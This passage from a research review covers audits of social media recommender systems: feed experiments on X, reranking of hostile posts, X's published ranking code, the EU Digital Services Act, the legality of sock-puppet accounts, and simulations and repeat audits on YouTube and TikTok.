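The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm changing whom people follow. After the experiment, they collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had begun on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed.

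These new follows also altered the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched back would still see posts from the activists they had discovered. Lum and Lazovich had simulated this kind of carry-over, and this experiment found it in real accounts.

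The same process could explain why Meta's experiment found no effect on attitudes. Its participants had used algorithmic feeds before the study, and a chronological feed would still have shown them the accounts they had found that way. Leaving a platform removes those accounts too, and a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. If this explanation is right, switching off Facebook's algorithm was a poor way to test whether it had already changed people's opinions, but the explanation isn't evidence that it had changed them.

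The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. No group switched the algorithm on and then off again, so nobody observed whether the new opinions last after the algorithm is switched off. The 60% figure comes from the small number of people who ran the extension at the end, and its confidence interval is wide (an estimate of 9.0 percentage points, with a range of 2.6 to 15.5). New follows also don't easily explain the whole effect. Switching the algorithm on made people 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account but 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively, so some people probably changed their minds because of posts from accounts they never followed.

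The asymmetry may instead have arisen because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. The 24% who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. If people who avoid the algorithm are unusually sensitive to what it shows them, switching it on would affect the average user less.

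These participants had probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it is the default. As Díaz Catalán points out, the study therefore doesn't measure how the algorithm affects people who are new to X.

Compliance is a smaller worry. The researchers relied mostly on participants' own reports, in which 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. They could check the setting directly for participants who ran the extension, and 89% of those were on the right feed. Participants who didn't keep to their assigned feed would have made the groups more alike, so the true effect of switching may be slightly larger than the estimate.

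The result may not apply elsewhere. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X has changed its system since. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in this setting was conservative. If he is right, the same algorithm might move opinion to the left in a country where left-wing posts attract the most engagement. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm promotes posts because they are conservative or because they are popular, but posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average (13,212 compared with 2,781).

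### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) altered X's algorithmic feed instead of comparing X's two feeds. Their 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts. The extension then displayed the posts in a new order.

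The model checked posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention, according to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

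The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, they either moved hostile posts far down the participant's feed or left the feed alone. In the other, with 529 participants, they either added hostile posts that fitted the participant's politics or left the feed alone. Each experiment lasted ten days, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven of treatment. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

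On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in American polarization, which sounds larger than two degrees because the national average moves slowly.

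In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more of them. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is not known whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasts. Most participants (74%) hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

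The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The first treatment reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second increased it by only 23%, yet the two effects were about equal in size. This may be because posts chosen to fit a person's politics have an especially strong effect. But both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could also be quite different.

### Why this doesn't test X's own ranking

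Piccardi and colleagues tested how hostile posts affect users. Their control groups saw X's ranked feed, and their treatment groups saw the same feed with hostile posts moved or added. The added posts came from other participants' feeds, so X might never have shown them to the people who received them. The experiment shows that a feed with more hostile posts makes people colder towards the other party, regardless of why the posts are there. Blaming X's ranking would also require evidence that it delivers more of these posts than some reasonable alternative does.

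Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed delivers more hostility than its chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues directly measured whether switching the algorithm on increases affective polarization and found no change. The two results are compatible because switching feeds changes many things at once. The algorithmic feed also brings in more entertainment and removes more than half the news, which could offset some of the effect of the hostile posts. The studies also ran at different times, one in the summer before an election year and the other during a presidential campaign.

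A longer experiment suggests that alternative rankings can reduce polarization, though not by much. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

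Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. These effects are small for months of altered feeds, although the extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, which weakens the argument that a platform must choose between engagement and a less polarizing feed. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

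### Does ranking change what people post?

All these experiments change what some users see while everyone else's feed stays the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses the effect of ranking on what people post. People who post learn which messages get attention under the ranking system, and the supply of content gradually changes for everyone.

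An experiment that compares feeds can miss the algorithm's effect on what politicians post. Suppose a politician writes ten posts a week, two of which attack opponents, and the algorithm gives each attack twice the exposure of any other post. The politician notices, and a year later six of the ten are attacks. If researchers then randomly assign followers to the two feeds, attacks make up 60% of this politician's posts in the chronological feed and 75% in the algorithmic one (12 of every 16 views), a difference of 15 percentage points. But before the politician adapted, attacks would have made up only 20% of the politician's posts in a chronological feed, so the algorithm is responsible for a rise of 55 points. The experiment misses 40 of those points because they affect both groups equally.

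If ranking has changed what politicians and journalists say everywhere, people who rarely use social media will hear it too. Comparing people by how much they use social media may miss that change, so small or absent effects on beliefs don't settle whether ranking is harmful. This argument is sound, and it is more specific than the general complaint that experiments on individuals can't detect harm to a whole society. It could apply to Garrett (2026). *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no statistically significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones.

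However, Clementson's argument fits both positive and null results, so it needs separate evidence, and the article is a commentary rather than a new study. X's algorithmic feed does give activists an incentive to change what they write, because it favours them over news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues found that it also brings conservative activists new followers. These findings don't show that anyone changed what they wrote, or that false claims became more common as a result.

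*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which the rankings changed as participants engaged with them, capturing some of the feedback that ordinary experiments leave out. Personalisation combined with a reward for engagement led to more polarized audiences and more extreme choices than a neutral ranking did. The study examined how an audience's choices affect what it sees next, but it did not examine what authors decide to write.

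Stray and colleagues argue that if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings, people would have a reason to write less divisive posts, and polarization would fall further than it did in the experiment. They could not test this, because changing the feeds of a few thousand participants across three huge platforms hardly affects how much attention anyone's posts receive.

A direct test would have to change authors' rewards. A platform could use a different ranking for everyone in some regions or communities and compare what people there post over the following months. Without a platform's help, researchers could follow the same authors before and after a known change, such as the new treatment of replies that X reportedly introduced in July 2026. Elections and other news would also affect what those authors wrote, so researchers would need a comparison group whose incentives had stayed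 the same, perhaps people who post similar material on another platform.

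## Published code, legal data access and audits required by law

Outsiders can also study a recommender system by reading its code, if the company publishes it, or by using a legal right to access internal data. X has published parts of its code since 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly audits and to share data with approved researchers.

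### What X has published and what it has withheld

X's first code release, on 31 March 2023, showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that this doesn't multiply the posts' reach by the same amount, because a score affects reach only through the feedback loop with users. The code didn't include the weights for likes, replies and other reactions, so the company had to publish them separately. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted" and incomplete, but saw nothing in it that looked inauthentic.

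PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X published the code for a rewritten system in January 2026 and that Musk promised monthly updates. A neural network based on Grok now predicts users' reactions from their past behaviour, with almost no hand-written rules. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X left out the reaction weights "for security reasons", along with the training data and the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

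Later releases filled some of these gaps. In May, X added a small pre-trained model and a script that runs the main steps together (Bessi, 2026). In August, it published the reaction weights and much of the filtering code, making the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

The August release still supplies only half of the scoring formula. It gives the weight on each reaction, but the predicted chance of that reaction comes from a neural network, which relies on a huge set of numbers learned from users' behaviour, known as its trained weights. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live network's trained weights among the omissions, along with the store of who follows whom, the advertising auction and some of the instructions given to the moderation models.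 Narayanan thinks platforms generally can't publish trained models without exposing private data. He also argues that the data matters more than the code, because two algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two datasets.

The published weights also keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the releases by a user named Mick, lists five weights for a predicted "not interested" response between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick also found that the public code lacked a switch controlling a new penalty for posts that fish for replies, so readers couldn't tell whether the penalty was active.

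Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. According to Taiwan's TechNews, Musk promised in July 2026 to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system.

### Following one post through the code

Code audits of recommender systems are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one examined news apps. They audited X's September 2025 code release, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced the finished feed back to the components that produced it, ignoring code the current system doesn't use.

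They illustrate the result with a paying subscriber's reply that X might show to someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. X can find the reply through about 35 sources, but unpublished settings determine which are active. The system drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule that is published in full. An unreleased model then predicts 15 reactions. All 30 reaction weights in the public code are set to zero, so the code as published would give every post the same score. Two further multipliers of 0.75, one for out-of-network posts and one for replies, would cut the score to 56% of its original value, unless X uses different numbers in practice. Finally, Grok may remove the reply as spam, but the release doesn't define spam.

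Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code in use depends on something X hasn't published. They also found 36 references to missing settings in code that no longer runs. If they hadn't checked which code was in use, they would have reported the 36 references as gaps in the current system.

The audit clarifies one earlier finding. Efstratiou and colleagues found that verification badges partly explained the visibility of right-leaning accounts in February 2023, and the code released the following month contained an explicit boost for subscribers. That boost was no longer running by September 2025. The ranking model still receives an author's verification status, but only X knows how much that affects ranking.

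X's code can also label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. The system can log how many posts of each kind it shows to each user, though this logging is off by default in the public code. If X has turned it on, the company already has the figures that auditors try to estimate with simulated accounts.

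### A political skew without a political rule

Suppose a system scores posts with weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and only posts scoring above 0.18 reach the feed. In last year's data, users replied to 3% of the posts they saw from party A and 2% of those from party B, and liked 10% of both. The model learns to predict the same rates:

Party A: 5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

Party B: 5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

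A typical post from party A gets into the feed and a typical post from party B doesn't, although the code mentions neither party. If party B's posts draw more replies the next year and the company retrains the model, the skew may reverse without any change to the code.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted by Leibniz-HBI, believes that right-wing and populist accounts on X attract a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional posts, and that the model has learned to promote such content. This fits Efstratiou and colleagues' finding about agitating posts, but it is an expert's opinion rather than a test of the model. On TikTok, visible engagement explained little of the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, so the same explanation may not apply to every platform.

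Someone with access to the live model could test it directly by scoring pairs of posts that differ only in the party they mention. Bekavac and Mayer propose this kind of test for verification status.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Several of the DSA's rules concern recommender systems. Article 27 applies to online platforms in general, except those run by small companies. The other rules in this table apply only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU:

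| Articles | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, civic discourse, public health and minors |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed not based on profiling |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers |

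The feed under Article 38 can be chronological, but a list of videos popular in the user's country could also qualify. Auditors can use such a feed as another baseline for the personalized one, though the comparison would miss any skew that both feeds share.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who meet certain conditions ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. To get internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and whether the data is necessary for studying a systemic risk in the EU. If a request would endanger security or trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes to it. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, but it isn't clear how many requests regulators have granted.

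According to Bekavac and Mayer, the Act doesn't mention source code among the data researchers may request, but doesn't exclude it either. They suggest requesting the information missing from their own analysis, such as the current reaction weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and a sample of labelled posts. Internal data could reveal a great deal about exposure, but it wouldn't by itself let researchers assign users to different feeds.

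### Legal audits and academic audits

An audit under Article 37 tests whether a platform has met its legal obligations. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. To check Article 27, the auditor has to compare the platform's public explanation with the actual system. To check Article 38, the auditor has to establish that users can find the alternative feed and that it works without profiling. Neither task involves measuring how much content from each party users see.

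A platform could therefore comply with both articles and still have a political skew. Ye and colleagues found that new X accounts that followed nobody saw more right-leaning than left-leaning authors. X could explain its parameters accurately and offer a second feed without changing that imbalance. The finding would matter more under Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess the risk to civic discourse and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

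Auditors who carry out legally required audits have far better access than academics, since the platform must give them the relevant data and answer their questions. But the platform also chooses and pays them. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that, without clear methods, audits could become "audit-washing", a way for companies to legitimise what they already do.

Meßmer and Degeling propose turning each broad risk into a scenario that auditors can test. A scenario specifies the people affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. For political skew, the scenario might be that, in the month before an election, a new user who follows nobody gets twice as many posts from one party as from another of similar size. An auditor could check that with simulated accounts, then use internal records to count the real users affected. Meßmer and Degeling also want auditors to publish enough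 detail for others to reproduce the test.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, none of which involved how X ranks posts. One was the design of the blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified an account when its owner had only bought a subscription. The others concerned X's archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers proper access to data.

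On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X got six months to carry out its commitments on transparency and researchers' access, so the deadline falls in January 2027. The Commission is examining X's ranking in a separate case. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and extended an earlier one to cover the risks of X's recommender systems, including the switch to a Grok-based system.

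On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA) through a "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned that people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

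This finding is about mental health, not political skew or misinformation. The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean repeated exposure to similar videos rather than a progression towards more extreme ones. Its finding is therefore consistent with that of Gong and colleagues, who found no rabbit holes of extreme mental-health content on TikTok.

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because it suspected that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules by demoting political content in their recommendations. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok said it was committed to transparency, but that the demand to loosen its data safeguards conflicted with EU privacy law.

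### US law and the ethics of running false accounts

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but does not entitle them to run sock puppets, which usually break a platform's terms of service. A platform can close the accounts and may sue for breach of contract. There has long been concern in the United States that running them could also be a crime, mainly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

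Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers who proposed the five audit designs in 2014, challenged that law with colleagues who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not violate the Act. The ruling covered only that criminal law, so companies can still enforce their contracts, and other courts don't have to follow it. Morosini and colleagues describe the case more broadly, as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service.

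The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and a year later the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research. A study of political skew may not count as security research, but the department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites in breach of their terms would not be enough for charges. A later administration could withdraw the policy.

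Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to anti-fraud laws. They noticed this while planning a study of online age checks. They had resolved the question of unauthorised access, but their plan still involved giving the systems false information. Researchers who use sock puppets also give false information when they register accounts with an invented name or birth date.

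Federal wire fraud normally requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and an account that only records a feed doesn't obviously involve one. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless think that researchers' lack of intent to profit doesn't settle the issue. They also point out that governments may have a motive to use criminal law against research on political disinformation, so even a weak case could discourage such research.

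The ethical questions depend on what the audit accounts do. An account that only reads a feed deceives the platform's software but hardly affects other people, while one that follows, likes or replies can mislead users and change what the system recommends to them. Morosini and colleagues got an exception from their university's ethics board and consulted a law clinic. Their agents liked roughly 14,000 posts but never wrote any. That is a tiny number of likes for a platform the size of X, though a few could matter for an obscure post, especially an abusive or false one. Auditors can reduce this risk by using only content that is already popular, as Tomlein and colleagues did on YouTube.

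## Simulations and repeat studies that test the audit methods

Auditors without a platform's internal data can rarely check whether their results are right. But they can test an audit on a simulated platform whose rules they know, or repeat an earlier audit to see whether its findings hold. Studies of both kinds have found that ordinary design choices, such as how many accounts a sock puppet follows, can change the size of a result and sometimes its direction.

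### A simulated Twitter

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) built a simulated version of Twitter from donated data. A browser extension had recorded 16.7 million tweet impressions for 739 active volunteers, along with about 91,000 likes and 21,000 retweets. The researchers trained models on these records to predict whether a user will like or retweet a given tweet.

The researchers then created 6,363 synthetic users. Each was based on a real account that took part in French political discussion, and followed the same people as that account. Every synthetic user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023. At each login, the simulation collected what the followed accounts had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours and arranged it in two feeds, one chronological and one algorithmic. The algorithmic feed ranked tweets by the chance of a like plus the chance of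 a retweet.

Auditors usually have to guess how many accounts a sock puppet should follow and how many tweets it should read in a session. The simulation shows how much those guesses matter. This table gives the median age of the tweets in each feed:

| Audit setting | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
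| Users follow realistic numbers of accounts | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.8 |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10.8 |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 |

The algorithmic feed hardly changed, but the chronological feed used as the baseline did. The top of a chronological feed always has fresh tweets for someone who follows many accounts, and the tweets get older further down. An audit will therefore understate how much older the algorithmic feed's tweets are if its accounts follow few people, and overstate the difference if it reads only the top of each feed.

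Short sessions also exaggerated the difference in the variety of authors. The algorithmic feed was 40% less varied than the chronological one with ten tweets per session, compared with 30% for realistic session lengths. The paper states that following few accounts may also exaggerate this difference, but the correlation it reports implies the opposite.

About three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, and the median session in the donated data was 30 tweets. The partisan accounts in Ye and colleagues' study of X followed only 14 accounts each. The study had no chronological baseline, so these ratios don't apply directly to its results, but X had far fewer posts to choose from for these accounts than it does for most real users.

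### How the right's advantage disappeared

Across all the synthetic users, tweets by far-right members of the French parliament appeared 69.6% more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the right gained more than the left. This resembles Huszár and colleagues' finding that Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then split the users by political leaning, which they inferred from the politicians each user followed. Within these groups, amplification favored each user's own side rather than the right in general. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from members of the centrist party LREM.

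A system that treats both sides alike can seem to favour one if that side has more users. Suppose each user's chronological feed shows ten tweets from their own side's politicians and four from the other side's, and the algorithmic feed shows 50% more from their own side and 30% fewer from the other. With 300 right-leaning users and 100 left-leaning ones, total views of right-wing politicians' tweets rise from 3,400 to 4,780, or 41%. Total views of left-wing politicians' tweets rise from 2,200 to 2,340, or 6%.

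The choice of measure could also reverse a result. Far-left users saw 34.4% more tweets by members of the far-left party LFI in the algorithmic feed, but the number of users who saw at least one such tweet fell by 9.7%. This can happen if the system shows more of these tweets to fewer people. For example, if 100 users see one tweet each in the chronological feed and 90 users see an average of 1.5 in the algorithmic feed, views rise by 35% while the number of viewers falls by 10%.

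In one exception to the general pattern, far-left users saw about twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians in the algorithmic feed. These politicians shared the users' hostility to elites, a similarity that a left–right scale cannot capture.

The simulation is a good reason to report results separately for users of different leanings, but it doesn't show that Huszár and colleagues' result was spurious. It did not reproduce Twitter's system closely. In the simulation, amplification of politicians in the general population ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, while Twitter's researchers had consistently found more than 100%. Separating users by leaning also doesn't always remove the right's advantage. When Morosini and colleagues did so on X in 2024, right-leaning posts gained about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

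The simulation's most important omission is the feedback loop. It builds each day's feed without using what the user liked the day before, so it can't show whether a small preference for one side grows over time. It also omits out-of-network posts and the effect of one user's retweet on what others see.

The simulation counts only likes and retweets, which may partly explain why it showed users more posts from their own side. Epstein and colleagues found that people on X mostly liked posts that fitted their values and replied to posts that didn't. A simulation that included replies might have shown users more posts from the other side.

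### Why random clicks lead to extremes

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a simpler model that does include feedback from a user's choices. They wanted to explain why sock puppets that follow YouTube's recommendations find increasingly extreme videos, while real people's browsing records suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

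The model has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much that user wants it. Far-left and far-right items have high utility for a few users and low utility for everyone else.

The recommender system knows nothing about politics. It finds the ten users whose past choices are most similar to the current user's, then scores each item:

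score = Σ (similarity × whether that user chose the item) / Σ similarity

If there were three similar users, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that only the first two had chosen would score 0.8. At each step, the system offers 20 items that the user hasn't chosen.

The model's users first build up histories by choosing what they want. The researchers then test new users who start with a single item. In one simulation, these users pick recommendations at random, much as a sock puppet might. In the other, they are more likely to pick items with higher utility for them.

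Users who picked items at random saw more and more far-left and far-right items, wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose modestly over 20 steps, from about 13% to 17%. The starting share was close to chance, since 12.5% of all items were far-right.

The likely reason is that an account that picks a far-right item at random starts to resemble the few users who love such items. The system then recommends other far-right items those users chose, and the account picks some of them too. A real centrist would usually ignore the first far-right item. Suppose three of 20 recommendations are far-right and a centrist wants each of them a tenth as much as any of the other 17. An account that picks at random has a 15% chance of choosing a far-right item, while the centrist has a chance of 0.3/17.3, or 1.7%.

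When users followed their preferences, those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. Even users who wanted far-right items chose fewer of them than they would have from the whole catalogue. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore say the system "deamplified" these items relative to the user's own preferences, rather than to another feed. This fits the browsing records Chen and colleagues collected.

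The researchers compare the model to an existence proof. It shows that both kinds of finding can be true of one system, but not that YouTube works this way. They ran it with only one set of parameters. Their explanation depends on how niche an item is, not how extreme, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. Because the simulated users' preferences never change, the model can't show whether recommendations gradually give people a taste for extreme material.

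### Which design choices matter on YouTube

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested audit methods on YouTube itself by changing one setting at a time. Their sock puppets watched 32 training videos, either fringe videos or popular ones on the same topics. They then watched a "seed" video on another subject and followed recommendations for ten steps.

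Accounts with different settings browsed YouTube within seconds of each other, so new uploads could not explain a difference between them. The researchers also ran accounts with identical settings at the same time, so they could subtract the variation that occurs even when settings are the same.

The single seed video affected the average view count of the recommended videos more than the 32 training videos did. Swapping a fringe seed for a popular one changed that average by 1.5 million or 2.9 million views, depending on the training videos, compared with 0.8 million or 1.8 million for swapping the training videos. The researchers compared only two seeds, so the sizes of these effects may not be typical. However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar effect of recent viewing in YouTube's sidebar.

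The results also depended on the number of steps. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, and the range of channels narrowed. An auditor who stopped after one step might conclude that YouTube promotes popular videos, while one who continued might conclude that it leads users towards niche ones.

Other choices made no significant difference. Accounts signed in to YouTube got similar recommendations to those YouTube recognised only by browser cookies, which supports Haroon and colleagues' use of sock puppets that weren't signed in. Watching 10% of each video had much the same effect as watching 25%.

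Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can save money by taking such shortcuts, but each of these comparisons used only four sets of recommendations per setting, which makes the conclusion less certain. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, they could not rule out an effect of 1.5 million views, as large as the smaller of the two seed effects.

They suggest that differences in seeds, watch times and the handling of accounts may explain why YouTube audits by Haroon and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues reached different conclusions about political bias. Their own results give the most support to the difference in seeds as an explanation.

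### Repeating TikTok audits after more than three years

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce two earlier audits of what makes TikTok personalise a feed. They ran pairs of accounts on the "For You" feed in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older audit. One account in each pair was a control, and the other differed in one respect, such as liking some videos or watching them for longer. Most accounts watched 250 videos in each of four sessions.

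The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's link to its code no longer worked, and the other team's code was missing essential parts. The original methods also had a flaw, because some accounts spent less time watching videos that matched their supposed interests than watching other videos.

TikTok had changed as well. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream. The researchers also had to keep rewriting their scripts because the structure of the web pages changed. TikTok banned five accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

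The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or it may simply not have registered the accounts' other actions. When the researchers used European privacy law to request the accounts' data, the viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary users who used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

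Pecher and colleagues, from the same institute, also used TikTok's website for their later audit. TikTok's recommendations may therefore have depended more on how long the audit accounts watched videos than on their likes and bookmarks. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes a method for auditing the mobile app instead, which should make this problem less likely.

The repeat study's conclusions also depended on how it measured personalisation. One measure was how much the average number of plays fell from the first 125 videos an account was shown to the last 125, on the theory that a personalised feed contains more niche videos. For accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, plays fell by 67%, compared with 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, plays fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. By this measure, likes and follows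 had a strong effect and watch time had none.

The hashtag results were the opposite. Only the accounts that watched some videos for longer ended up with feeds less similar to their controls' feeds, and by just one or two percentage points.

The results also depended on which videos the accounts liked. Liking videos at random made the feeds of the two accounts in a pair about 9 points more similar, but liking videos about set interests, such as food, pets and gaming, hardly changed their similarity. These interests are so popular that a personalised feed could be full of videos about them without its average play count falling.

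The choice of measure also affects the results of other TikTok research. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which the pro-Palestinian side had nearly five times as many views per video on average but a lower median. A few very popular videos can produce that pattern.

### Three reasons a finding may fail to repeat

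If a repeat audit gets a different result, the algorithm may have changed, the content may have changed, or the first result may have been an artefact, meaning that the method produced it. Different records help to identify each cause:

| Possible cause | Useful records |
|---|---|
| The algorithm changed | Dated versions of the code, weights and trained model |
| The content changed | Every post the accounts saw, and a sample of what else was available |
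| The first result was an artefact | The audit's code and settings, results from identical accounts, and the platform's log of their actions |

To check whether the audit design caused a difference in results, researchers can run the old and new designs side by side, as Chandio and colleagues did with different settings. If the results differ by more than those of identical accounts, the design is probably responsible, because both audits test the same algorithm and content. Researchers who have the original data can also recalculate the first result with another measure.

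Records of the posts available and the posts recommended show whether a feed changed more than the supply did. Suppose right-leaning videos make up 60% of political uploads and 70% of the political videos in a feed, and two years later they make up 40% and 50%. Both shares fell by 20 points, so the change in supply could explain the change in the feed without a new algorithm. If the share of uploads had stayed at 60%, supply could not explain the change.

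Researchers need to save posts when their accounts receive them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) looked up posts that TikTok and Instagram had shown to sock puppets, in some cases months earlier. By then, users or platforms had deleted or hidden some of them.

A change in the algorithm is the hardest to confirm from outside. Bekavac and Mayer want X to publish a new version of its code whenever it changes the live system, so that auditors can match their findings to a version. Retraining can also change a feed, so the clearest test would be to have the old and new models score the same stored posts for the same users. This would require the platform's help.

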